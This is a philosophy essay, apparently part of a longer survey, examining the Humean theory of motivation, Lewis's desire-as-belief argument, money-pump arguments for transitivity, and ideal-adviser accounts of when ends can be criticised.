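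Others describe direction of fit in terms of what ought to happen. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends such an account after criticising both Smith and Humberstone. One version is that beliefs ought to change to fit the world, while the world ought to change to fit our desires. The second half is hard to accept as it stands because, as Frost points out, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit somebody's desire to commit murder out of curiosity. Another version is that we should hold a belief only if it is true, but may have a desire before it is satisfied. Sobel and Copp object that this assumes we can already tell truth from satisfaction, which direction of fit was partly meant to explain.

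An account of this kind also makes Smith's third step harder to defend. *The Motivating Power of the A Priori Obvious* (2018) asks why the belief that I must achieve something can't count as having a goal, if having a goal means being in a state that makes a demand on the world. Smith's answer is that beliefs have the wrong functional role. So he has to go back to tendencies, and he can't rely on the idea of a demand to show that only desires supply goals.

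Frost concludes that the idea of direction of fit is hopeless, and that Anscombe never held it. When the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did. Nothing is wrong with his desire for butter, or with the world for not satisfying it. On this reading, Anscombe was comparing two kinds of things that can be mistaken, a mental state and an event, so there was no reason to expect beliefs and desires to mirror one another. This removes a popular support for the Humean theory of motivation, but the theory could still be true.

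### States that fit both ways

Many philosophers think that moral judgements are beliefs and also accept judgement internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is necessarily motivated to some degree to act on it. If both claims are true, a moral belief seems to need a desire's direction of fit as well as its own. Philosophers call such a state a "besire". Smith thinks the idea is incoherent, because when someone perceives that not-p, their besire that p would tend both to disappear, as a belief does, and to endure, as a desire does.

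Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, replies that the two tendencies can concern different things. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Smith illustrate the same point with the belief that racism is wrong. This belief may dispose people to try to reduce racism, though it does not dispose them to make it the case that racism is wrong. They would still give up the belief if they became convinced that racism was not wrong. Such a state could coherently fit the world in one respect and change it in another.

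Smith also objects that one of the two supposed halves can exist without the other. Suppose a woman with severe depression still thinks she ought to visit her sick brother but has lost all motivation to go. If her judgement and her motivation were a single state, she could not have lost one and kept the other. Bromwich answers that Smith merely assumes that depression leaves the judgement intact. Clinical studies have found that depressed people often think irrationally and view themselves, their surroundings and their future too negatively, so perhaps the woman no longer fully believes or understands what she says.

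These studies show that depression affects thinking, but they fall far short of showing that this particular belief has gone. If the woman feels guilty about staying at home, apologises to her brother and asks somebody else to visit him, it is hard to see what part of the belief she could be missing. Bromwich considers the alternative that moral beliefs motivate people only when nothing interferes, but rejects it because it would make it unclear that the motivation was built into the belief.

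Bromwich also denies that moral beliefs are special, since she thinks all beliefs can motivate. In her example, Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. But when a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head, though she has no wish to deceive anyone, and she shows no surprise when an article says that they are not endangered. It is hard to make sense of the claim that she believed it. This suggests that believing something involves being disposed to speak and act in certain ways, but a Humean can agree and say that those ways depend on what the person wants. Nearly everyone has some desire to answer questions truthfully, so we seldom notice it.

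### Desires that come from seeing a reason

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepts that every intentional action involves a desire, but he denies that this establishes the Humean view. Some desires, like hunger, simply come over us. Others are what he calls motivated desires, which we have because we recognise a reason.

Suppose Irene reads her pension statement, sees that she will have very little to live on at seventy, concludes that she had better save, and sets up a monthly transfer. It is true that she wants to provide for her old age. But on Nagel's view, this may only mean that the prospect of poverty at seventy has moved her to save. She need not have had the desire already and merely learned from the statement how to satisfy it.

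A Humean will reply that Irene must have cared about her future all along. Perhaps she did, but Smith's argument does not show it. At most, it shows that she is in a state with a goal when she sets up the transfer, not how she came to be in that state. An early reply to Smith, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), argued that he had not identified the central issue between the two sides, let alone settled it in the Humeans' favour. Nagel's distinction suggests that the origin of desires is at least one issue that matters more than their presence.

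Jonathan Dancy gives desires a still smaller role. He has defended pure cognitivism, on which only beliefs motivate Irene, roughly one about how things stand and one about how they will be if she acts. On this view, her desire is the state of being motivated, so it can't be part of what motivates her. According to Darwall's *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* (2003), Dancy concludes in *Practical Reality* that neither the fact that one desires something nor the state of desiring it is ever a motivating reason.

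This last claim is plausible if a motivating reason is something the agent takes to count in favour of acting. If someone asked Irene why she is saving, she would mention how little she will have, and probably not her desires. But a Humean can agree and still ask why this fact moved Irene and not her brother, who is equally well informed. Dancy could answer that a belief may be enough to move one person and not another because their circumstances or character differ, and that these differences need not be among the things that motivate them. The Humean will suspect that one of the differences is a desire.

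T. M. Scanlon asks what we ordinarily mean by desire. He says a person has a desire in the "directed-attention sense" when the thought of something keeps occurring to them in a favourable light, so that they keep noticing what can be said for it. Someone who has to tell a friend bad news usually has no such desire to do it, but does it anyway because they see a reason to. Scanlon thinks seeing a reason is what motivates us even when we also have a desire.

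The remark "I don't want to tell her" is weak evidence against the Humean theory of motivation, though. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* argues that we sometimes deny that people have desires we know they have. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, suggests that "want" in everyday speech often covers only positive desires, not aversions. The person with bad news may be averse both to leaving a friend uninformed and to seeing her upset. This would explain why either choice is unpleasant and doesn't feel like getting what one wants.

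### Sinhababu's theory and its evidence

Sinhababu's own version of the Humean theory has two parts. In his 2009 article he states them roughly as follows:

- **The Desire-Belief Theory of Action.** Nobody acts without a desire, and no mental state is necessary for action besides a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.
- **Desire Out? Desire In!** Reasoning can change what a person desires only if it starts from another desire.

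On this division, Nagel accepts the first part and rejects the second, while Scanlon rejects both. Sinhababu presents both parts as claims about human psychology, so he doesn't need Smith's definition of desire, but he must show that desires have recognisable effects and that these effects are present whenever people act.

Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, uses hunger to illustrate the traces of desire. Hungry people are motivated to eat, but they also enjoy hearing that dinner is coming and dislike hearing that it isn't. They notice food and think about it more than other people do. The smell of cooking strengthens all of these effects. Sinhababu suggests that when something we want becomes more likely, our pleasure is roughly proportional to the strength of the desire multiplied by the increase in probability. Aversions such as fear of spiders work similarly, but they bring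 anxiety and relief instead of disappointment and delight. He also cites Timothy Schroeder's work on the neurological structures behind desire's effects on motivation and pleasure.

The hardest case for Sinhababu is action from duty, which often doesn't feel like doing what one wants. He imagines a teacher who has promised to return papers tomorrow and then hears about a party tonight. If she is tempted, missing the party seems dreary, but facing her students without their papers fills her with dread, as we would expect if she had a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to breaking her promise. If she isn't tempted, she stays and marks the papers, though the thought of her duty may hardly stir her. Sinhababu explains this by saying that breaking a promise is an abstract idea and seems a remote possibility to someone reliable, so she doesn't picture it vividly. If she pictured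 her students' faces, the feeling would become stronger.

An opponent could say that the belief that she ought to mark the papers produces all these feelings directly. Sinhababu replies that everybody has to accept aversions anyway, to explain why people feel anxious and move away when bees surround them. If aversions can also explain how duty feels, it is simpler not to give beliefs the same powers. This argument is reasonable, but simplicity counts only between theories that explain the evidence equally well. Another neo-Humean, reviewing Sinhababu's book *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks that some of its explanations succeed and others fail.

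The evidence for the second part of the theory is weaker. Stephen Darwall imagines Roberta, who has grown up comfortably and knows only vaguely that other people suffer. At university she sees a film about textile workers with lung disease, whose employers illegally broke up their attempts to unionize. She is shocked, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks her awareness of the workers' suffering gave her a new desire that did not arise from an older one.

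Sinhababu thinks Roberta's shock shows that she was already averse to others' suffering, because people feel dismay when they learn that the world is further from what they want than they had supposed. Roberta had seldom shown this aversion because nothing in her sheltered life had aroused it. He compares it with his own desire that his mother not come to harm, which rarely occupies him because he knows she is safe. He also imagines Pinkerton, who understands the workers' situation as vividly as Roberta does but despises them, and who leaves the film hoping to work for the management.

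Roberta's shock suggests that she had an aversion by the time she felt it, but doesn't show that she had one before she took in what the film showed. If recognising a reason can create an aversion, as Nagel's followers believe, the new aversion could produce the shock a moment later. Both accounts therefore predict the same feelings in the cinema. To tell them apart, we would need to know more about Roberta's earlier life, such as whether she used to wince when another child fell over. She very probably did, and it is hard to find anyone without some such history, which makes it difficult to test what reasoning could do without an earlier desire. Pinkerton's case is also less decisive than it looks, because Darwall can say that Pinkerton has the same facts as Roberta but fails to see the workers' suffering as a reason to help.

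### Why instrumentalism does not follow

Suppose the first part of Sinhababu's theory is true, and nobody ever acts without a desire. Suppose also that, unlike in Rawls's story, the grass-counter can care about other things. One afternoon he thinks about the old woman next door, who has nobody to talk to. He tries to imagine what her days are like, and concludes that her loneliness matters and is a reason for him to visit her. This conclusion makes him want her to be less lonely, for her own sake. The next day he knocks on her door.

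He acts from a desire together with a belief that a visit will help, as the Humean theory of motivation requires. Every later visit can be explained the same way. Yet he has a final end he didn't have the day before, and he acquired it by reasoning about what matters. If this is possible, the Humean theory is compatible with the view that reason can give us new ends.

Smith, the best-known defender of the Humean theory of motivation, holds in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that when someone believes an action is right, reasoning can lead that person to a new desire to do it. Sinhababu objects that this sides with the Kantians against Hume, since it makes the passions slaves of reason. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith now thinks his book gave the wrong answer about whether, and why, desires for things for their own sake are open to reasoned criticism, but he still hopes to find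 a better one by asking what it is to be an agent. He has therefore never thought that the Humean theory settled the dispute about final ends.

The second part of Sinhababu's theory would rule out the story as I told it. The grass-counter's reflections could have led him to visit his neighbour only if he already had some relevant desire, such as a dormant aversion to other people's suffering. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, many opponents of instrumentalism would reject this claim. They point out that reflecting on evidence can change what we believe, and ask why responding to reasons could not similarly change what we intend.

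Even if Sinhababu is right about which desires human reasoning can produce, that doesn't settle instrumentalism's claim about which desires can be irrational. If a man is certain that his neighbours are poisoning his water, we call his belief irrational because it fits his evidence so badly, even if no argument could change his mind. Ruth took a similar view of the grass-counter at the pond, and she could still hold it if he were unable to reason his way to caring about the woman next door. An instrumentalist could insist that we may call a desire irrational only if reasoning could change it, but that claim would need a separate defence, and we don't accept the same rule for beliefs.

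Sinhababu also says that his theory is true only of human beings. He thinks there could be other agents whose beliefs gave them new desires without the help of old ones. So even if his theory is right about all human beings, reason might still be able to do more than serve an agent's existing desires.

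## Does decision theory show that desires are not beliefs about what is good?

David Lewis made an argument that, unlike Sinhababu's theory, would apply to any agent that learns rationally from evidence, human or not. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996), he argued that no such agent could always want things exactly as strongly as it believed them to be good, because learning something new could make the two differ.

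Lewis begins with a case that an opponent of Hume might use. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. The opponent says that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that your desire to hire the best candidate is a cold one. He adds that nobody ever claimed that only warm desires could move us.

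According to a passage quoted in *Doing What Is Best*, Lewis uses "desire" for any state that moves us. So an anti-Humean who thinks your belief moved you has to say that the belief is a desire or that the two necessarily go together. Lewis tries to rule out both options by assigning numbers to beliefs and desires.

### The equation

Your credence in a claim A, written C(A), is your confidence that A is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Your credence in B given A, written C(B | A), is the share of your confidence in A that falls on cases where B is true as well. V(A) is how much you want A to be true. Since A could usually come true in several ways, V(A) is an average of the values of those ways, weighted by how likely each is given A:

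V(A) = Σ C(Eᵢ | A) × V(A and Eᵢ)

Suppose that Meane, if hired, will either write a brilliant book, which is worth 1 to you, or write nothing, which is worth 0. If you think the book has a 30 per cent chance given that the department hires Meane, hiring Meane is worth 0.3 to you.

When you learn something, you conditionalise, which means that your new credence in any claim is your old credence in it given what you have learned. You set your credence in the possibilities that the news excludes to 0 and scale up your credences in the rest until they add up to 1.

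Lewis writes A° (pronounced "A-halo") for the claim that A is good. His target, the desire-as-belief thesis, is that for every claim A there is a claim A° such that, for every rational agent:

V(A) = C(A°)

If you are 80 per cent confident that hiring Meane would be good, you want it to degree 0.8. In this simple version, things are either good or not, with nothing in between.

### How the match breaks

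Let A be the claim that the department hires Meane, and A° the claim that hiring Meane would be good. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Suppose you learn A. Your credence in A° becomes C(A° | A), so by the equation this is now how much you want A.
2. But learning A doesn't change how much you want A. V(A) was already an average over the ways in which A could be true, weighted by how likely they are given A.
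3. So C(A° | A) must equal C(A°). In other words, finding out that the department has hired Meane can't affect your confidence that hiring Meane would be good.
4. The equation is meant to hold whatever you learn, so this independence must also survive whatever you learn.

It doesn't survive. Suppose you give A and A° a credence of 1/2 each and treat them as independent. A colleague who has seen the minutes and whose judgement you trust completely then tells you that at least one is true: either the department has hired Meane, or hiring Meane would have been good.

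| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Department hires Meane, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Department hires Meane, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Department doesn't hire Meane, but it would be good to | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Department doesn't hire Meane, and it would not be good to | 1/4 | 0 |

Your credence that hiring Meane would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But your credence that it would be good, given that the department hires Meane, is still 1/2, because the two possibilities in which Meane is hired are still equally likely. The news also hasn't given you a reason to want Meane hired more than before, since it only excluded a possibility in which Meane isn't hired. So V(A) stays at 1/2, but according to the equation it should be 2/3.

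Williams points out that the same thing happens with any numbers that give some credence to all four possibilities. Weakening the equation to say that the two sides are nearly equal or merely proportional doesn't help much either. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) notes that either side can be much larger than the other, so the argument also works against these weaker claims.

### Could we block one of the steps?

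Bradley and Stefánsson's *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016) rejects the second step. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which V(A) is usually taken to measure how welcome the news of A would be. An earlier draft of the paper (2015) gives the example of someone who is almost certain they will survive the day and so wouldn't be very excited to hear it. Once you are certain of A, being told A is not news, and Jeffrey assigns a value of zero to learning nothing new. So V(A) usually does change when you learn A.

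This seems right about news, but it may not be enough to defend the equation. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves say that the change comes from where we put the zero on the scale, and that it needn't affect which outcomes are better than others. Williams holds the values of complete possibilities fixed, and the second step then follows from the formula for V(A).

Bradley and Stefánsson also reject the simple equation for a different reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard and will drown unless someone helps. You are 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann, and 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save both. The equation implies that you should want to save both only slightly more than you want to save Ann. But most of us would want it about twice as much, and after pulling Ann out we would go to great lengths to reach Bob. The equation measures how sure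 you are that something is good, not how good it is. Allowing degrees of goodness would solve this, but Lewis gave a similar updating argument against a version with degrees.

Williams questions whether a rational person could learn only the colleague's news, that A or A° is true. We can accept that people should learn by conditionalising without accepting that every claim can be learned on its own. But this would save the equation only if someone had a principled account of which things we can learn, and the colleague's remark doesn't seem especially strange.

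Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate purely factual claims from purely evaluative ones and consider agents who treat the two as independent. If such an agent learns only facts, her confidence in the evaluative claims never changes, and the equation can hold throughout. The colleague's remark mixes fact and value, so this result does not cover it.

But if "hiring Meane would be good" is purely evaluative, then, oddly, finding out that Meane bullies students can't make the agent any less confident of it. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version applies the equation only to complete descriptions of the facts, which would already include how Meane treats students. We could then no longer use the equation to work out how much she should want ordinary things like hiring Meane.

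Others have suggested switching to causal decision theory, which weighs outcomes by what would happen if A were true rather than by what A is evidence for. This blocks the second step as it stands. Williams argues that versions of the conflict arise again on several standard ways of formulating causal decision theory, and that the one way of avoiding them has its own problems.

### Is it the right equation?

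Huw Price, in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), changed the equation instead. As Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, reports it, Price's version is:

V(A) = C(A° | A)

This fits the example, where both sides are 1/2 before and after the colleague speaks. It also makes sense in its own right, because how much you want Meane hired should depend on how likely hiring Meane is to be good in the cases where it happens. The colleague made you more confident that hiring Meane would be good only by ruling out a case in which Meane isn't hired and wouldn't have been a good choice.

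Lewis replied that Price's equation amounts to a different thesis, which he called Desire by Necessity. To see why, consider possibilities so specific that they settle everything, including what is good. Each is either good or not, so by Price's equation each has a value of 1 or 0. Let G be the claim that one of the good ones is actual. V(A) is then simply your credence that things will turn out well given A:

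V(A) = C(G | A)

Lewis called this thesis "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and did not try to refute it. On Campbell's reconstruction, Lewis objected only that it wasn't the kind of anti-Humeanism he was discussing, because it implies that all rational agents ultimately want the same thing. Under this thesis, two agents with the same starting credences and the same evidence could never differ in their desires.

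That is a large concession, because a realist who thinks that reason requires everyone to want what is good can accept Desire by Necessity as it stands. On this view, an agent's beliefs affect how much they want to hire Meane in a way any Humean would recognise, by changing how likely it seems that hiring Meane will lead to something they already want. The difference from the Humean view is that a rational agent cannot fail to want G.

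Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, reached a similar view by asking who was ever committed to Lewis's target. He thinks that neither Humeans nor anti-Humeans need accept it. Both should say instead that a rational person wants things to the degree that she expects good from them. If Gᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree i, then:

V(A) = Σ i × C(Gᵢ | A)

With only two degrees of goodness, 1 and 0, this is Desire by Necessity. With more, it can explain why you want to save both Ann and Bob so much more than you want to save Ann alone. Broome thinks the two sides disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans say a world's goodness ultimately depends on people's desires, and anti-Humeans deny this.

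Williams agrees that Broome's version is consistent, but says it is natural to want a version in which believing "giving this money to charity is good" could motivate someone directly. In Broome's formula, only beliefs about how good whole worlds are can do that. The formula may also have another problem. In *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

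Campbell thinks Lewis's original equation needs no replacement. He argues that if it is true, your credence in A° must equal your credence that something good happens given A. A° would then already be conditional on A, so learning A couldn't change your credence in it. The table would therefore be wrong to treat A and A° as separate claims that we can combine freely. But in 1976 Lewis had argued that, except in trivial cases, your credence in a fixed claim can't always match a conditional credence. Campbell replies that this older result is controversial, and that relying on it would mean giving a different argument. That is true, but if the older result is correct, Campbell has found another contradiction in the equation.

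### Letting "good" vary with the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it keeps A° fixed while your credences change. Suppose "good" works more like "here", so that what you say when you call something good depends partly on your state of mind. Then "hiring Meane would be good" may express one claim before the colleague speaks and another afterwards. Your credence in the old claim rises to 2/3, but this doesn't matter if your credence in the new one is 1/2.

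Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new claim each time, we can nearly always find one with the right credence. "This coin will land heads" also has a credence of 1/2, but it doesn't mean that hiring Meane would be good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories of ethics specify which claim it is. According to the subjectivism G. E. Moore described, for example, "this is good" means that the speaker approves of it.

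A drawback is that people who seem to disagree may not be contradicting each other. If I say that hiring Meane would be good and you say that it wouldn't, I have reported my approval and you have reported your disapproval, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that we could still have something to discuss if we assumed that our minds work alike, because the difference would then suggest that one of us had made a mistake. This will hardly satisfy a realist, who thinks that the goodness of hiring Meane is not a matter of our approval.

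Their proposal about "right" is more useful to a realist. Many consequentialists think that the right act is the one with the best expected results, given what the agent believes. A doctor who prescribes the drug that her evidence favours acts rightly in this sense, even if it turns out to harm the patient. So what is right depends on the doctor's credences, though what is good for the patient does not. This avoids Lewis's proof, but it doesn't yet show that the strength of her desire to prescribe the drug should equal her confidence that prescribing it is right.

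### Which views the result touches

Lewis's argument counts against anyone who thinks that the strength of a rational desire always matches one's confidence in a fixed claim that its object is good. Not all of these people are anti-Humeans. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, a subjectivist might say that rational people want things to the degree that they believe those things will satisfy their desires, and Lewis's argument would apply to that view too.

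The argument does not refute the view that a belief about what is good can produce a desire. In the story of the grass-counter and his lonely neighbour, his new desire did not have to be exactly as strong as his belief. Nor does the argument refute judgement internalism, which requires only some motivation, however weak. The example depends on your being unsure whether hiring Meane would be good. If you were certain that it would be, and thought there was some chance that Meane would be hired, you would also be certain that it was good given that Meane was hired. Lewis's equation and Price's would then both give your desire full strength.

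Lewis also does not challenge the view that every rational agent wants what is good for its own sake. But decision theory does not support this view either, because the formula V(A) = C(G | A) works equally well whatever proposition G is. For example, if G is the claim that the grass-counter spends his life counting grass, the formula describes him just as well.

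## How far can ends be criticised by appeal to the agent's own desires?

Decision theory doesn't tell people what to want, but it does restrict how their preferences may fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Instrumentalists can therefore use it to criticise people without condemning any single end. The best-known restriction is transitivity. If A ≿ B means that someone likes A at least as much as B, then for any three options:

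if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C

The plainest way to break this rule is to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Sixty dollars for nothing

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses a story set in 1955 to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences. You have an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. You prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the pay is much better. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it is more prestigious for slightly less money. But you prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean will exchange contracts for a $20 bribe each time.

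| You hand back | You receive | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Full professor, $5,000 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| Assistant professor, $6,000 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| Associate professor, $5,500 | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

You now have the contract you started with but $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process. Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument appeals to instrumentalists because you are worse off by your own standards, whatever anyone else thinks of professorships.

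You could avoid this if you saw it coming. Suppose you know about all three offers, and that refusing one ends the negotiations. You can work out that if you took the second swap, you would be an associate professor on paper and would then pay to become a full professor, leaving you where you began but poorer. So you stop after the first swap, with a job you prefer to the original one. Gustafsson agrees that foresight protects you from the simple pump, but argues that people who look ahead would still lose money in other sequences of offers.

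The argument also doesn't depend on caring about money. As Gustafsson says, people who don't care about money can give it away without being irrational, but an exploiter can then ask for something they do care about. A grass-counter with circular preferences among three lawns could give up minutes of counting.

However, a grass-counter need not have circular preferences. If he ranks outcomes purely by how many blades he gets to count, his preferences are transitive, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. He can also deal with risk as expected utility theory requires, by ranking gambles according to the probability-weighted average number of blades, the same kind of average that Lewis used. Offered either 1,000 blades for certain or an even chance of 2,400 or none, he compares 1,000 with 1,200 and takes the gamble. Anyone who ranks gambles by such an average, whether of blades counted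 or windows broken, satisfies all the theory's basic axioms, so no test of this kind can show that his preferences are irrational.

Some people think this shows that rationality requires more than consistency. Pauer-Studer (2007), in *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical Reason*, discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a person who cuts off their own toes. Switching from a blunt knife to a sharp one makes this person more efficient, but we would hardly call their behaviour rational overall. Pauer-Studer concludes that we need a standard for assessing ends as well. An instrumentalist can reply that losing their toes would deprive nearly everybody of other things they want, such as being able to walk easily. The example therefore has to involve someone with no such wants, and our reaction to ordinary people may be a poor guide to that case.

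### Maurice's holidays

John Broome argues that a Humean isn't even entitled to demand consistency. His *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme from moderate Humeans. Both believe that no preference is irrational on its own, but moderates also believe that some sets of preferences are irrational together, for example because they break transitivity. Most instrumentalists are moderates, and Broome thinks their position is unstable.

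Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his main example. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But offered a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. This looks like a circle. Maurice says that it isn't, because staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down the mountains, but not if he had turned down Rome. He therefore has four options in mind, which he ranks like this:

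1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

There is no circle in this list.

Such redescriptions are often proper. In another of Sen's examples, a guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but leaves the big apple for the host when the choice is between the two apples. The guest is being polite, and we would misdescribe the choice if we left that out.

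But anyone can use this defence. The professor could say that being a full professor after turning down an associate professorship is a different option from being one after turning down an assistant professorship. If an option counts as different whenever its alternative is different, no option ever appears in two pairwise choices. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an option, so no pattern of choices would violate it. The money pump doesn't help either, since the professor could claim to have paid $60 for something new.

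To stop this, Broome says, we need a rational limit on which differences count. We could say that two outcomes are distinct only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference doesn't justify a preference. Either way, some preferences would be irrational on their own, which no Humean can accept. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion that the moderate "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

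James Dreier replies that it depends on what Maurice cares about. If Maurice does care about looking like a coward, his preferences are rational. If he never noticed that they form a circle, or noticed but doesn't care what he turned down, they are irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because by choosing home he would be turning down mountaineering, not Rome. But he can still have a preference about it, and that preference would show that he cares about the distinction and isn't just using it as an excuse.

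Mamou thinks the test is neither necessary nor sufficient. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing more than staying at home, and Rome more than skiing, but Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she may well fail the test, because the difference she cares about concerns Rome. Alanis is just like Mauricette except that she happens to pass, but what she says about staying at home and mountaineering doesn't explain her circular preferences.

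These cases show that Dreier's test is too narrow, but they don't seem to damage his basic idea, since we could ask Mauricette about the distinction that matters to her. Mamou objects that people would then have to consult endless preferences about impossible choices before they could call themselves rational. That may be true, but a person can care about being homesick without having gone through all those preferences, and others can often find this out by asking.

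Philip Pettit also considers the reasons behind preferences, arguing that people want outcomes because of their properties. An evening at the cinema may attract John as entertainment and put him off because it will disappoint his mother. We therefore have to know which properties move him to know which outcomes to treat as the same, and for this we need ordinary psychology as well as decision theory. Mamou finds the appeal to ordinary psychology unconvincing and wants a separate theory of how agents should represent their choices, but agrees that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent.

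If Dreier or Pettit is right, moderate Humeans can keep transitivity without saying that any preference is irrational in itself. Any pattern of choices would be permissible for somebody with suitably strange concerns, but most people don't have those concerns, so transitivity still applies to them. The professor who cares only about salary and rank, and not about which contracts came before, has wasted $60. Broome has shown that we can't show that anyone is irrational from their choices alone. This is a problem for economists who hoped to do without claims about people's minds, but an instrumentalist can accept it.

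### What people would want if they knew more

A consistent set of desires may still rest on ignorance. Hume allowed us to criticise a passion based on a false belief, and many of his successors go further and ask what a person would want if they had all the relevant facts clearly in mind. Bernard Williams builds a similar correction into his account of reasons.

Richard Brandt developed one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Suppose Tomas grew up hungry and now hoards money, though he has far more than he will ever spend and no longer wants it for anything. Brandt would have him bring the facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, at moments when they bear on what he is doing. For example, he might picture his bank balance each time he refuses himself a warm coat. Brandt calls this cognitive psychotherapy, and it doesn't involve telling Tomas what is worth wanting. Brandt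 counts the desire to hoard as irrational if it would fade under this treatment and rational if it would survive.

This goes beyond instrumentalism as Fehige defines it, because Tomas wants money for its own sake and Brandt still calls his desire irrational. But many Humeans are comfortable with the standard, since it depends on how Tomas himself would react to facts. That dependence also means it does not reliably count odd ends as irrational. Rawls's grass-counter enjoys only counting grass and can't be changed. Even vivid facts about lawns might leave him as keen as ever.

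Peter Railton asks what a better-informed version of a person would want their actual self to want, rather than what that version would want for itself. These can differ. A walker lost in the fog has good reason to want a map, but a fully informed version of the walker would have no use for one. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Railton uses this to explain what is good for Lonnie, and the advice has a recognisable authority because it comes from someone who shares his basic concerns. But for the same reason, the adviser of someone content to count blades of grass may simply help him find a better place to do it, without criticising the end itself.

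Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* requires more of the adviser than knowledge of all the relevant facts. On Smith's account, fully rational people also try to make their desires into a unified whole. Somebody who wants to help this neighbour, that colleague and the man at the bus stop may find that a general concern for people makes better sense of all three desires. Smith thinks that everyone who carried this process through would end up wanting the same things done in the same circumstances. Part of his argument is that people who disagree about what there is reason to do seem to contradict each other, whereas both could be right if each were talking only about what their own ideal self would want. He also points out that moral argument has already produced a good deal of agreement, for instance about slavery.

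Worsnip notes in *Immorality and Irrationality* that many people regard the question of whether immorality always involves irrationality as one of the deepest in moral philosophy, and that Kantians typically say yes and Humeans no. If ideal advisers all converged on moral aims, the Kantian answer would follow from a theory that began with desires. Smith has continued to defend theories that begin with desires, and argues in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* that Derek Parfit's objections to subjectivism are mistaken.

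The weak point in Smith's argument is the claim that people's desires would converge. People who unify their desires start from the ones they have, so someone who loves counting may end up with a unified devotion to counting. Sharon Street has described eccentrics with bizarre aims who seem to have made no mistake in unifying their desires. Agreement about slavery is some evidence that people with roughly similar concerns can reach the same conclusion through argument, but it is much weaker evidence that people who share none of our concerns would do so. Smith accepted in the book that without convergence there would be no normative reasons of the kind he described.

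### Why correct people's desires at all?

David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" raises a more general problem. If our desires make things worth wanting, why shouldn't we take them as they are, without first correcting them through information and calm reflection? We make sure a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to get it right. Someone who thinks that certain things are worth wanting whether or not we want them can likewise say that information and calm reflection make us better at finding out what those things are. But if the watch made it whatever time it showed, as our desires are supposed to make things worth wanting, it couldn't be wrong, and there would be no point in changing the battery.

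One answer is that if the theory doesn't correct desires, it gives silly results, such as that Lonnie should drink milk. But this doesn't show that the theory can explain the correction it needs. David Sobel's better answer is that we want things as they really are, and a person who is wrong about what something is like hasn't yet had the chance to form an attitude to it. Enoch was not satisfied, and his *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* returns to the point that philosophers who base normative facts on our responses usually privilege some responses instead of counting all our actual ones.

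Sobel's answer seems good enough for plain mistakes. If Clara wants to live in a village because she imagines it is quiet, but it lies under a flight path, this village isn't what she wants. More ambitious corrections are harder to justify in this way. Allan Gibbard imagined an honest official who would start taking bribes if he dwelt vividly on everything the money could buy. We would not say that he had discovered what he really has reason to want. Saying that dwelling on luxuries distorts his judgement assumes we already know that honesty matters more. Sobel himself noticed another difficulty. To compare every kind of life from the inside, an adviser would have to know what it is like to be Amish and unaware of most of the alternatives, while also knowing what all the alternatives are like.

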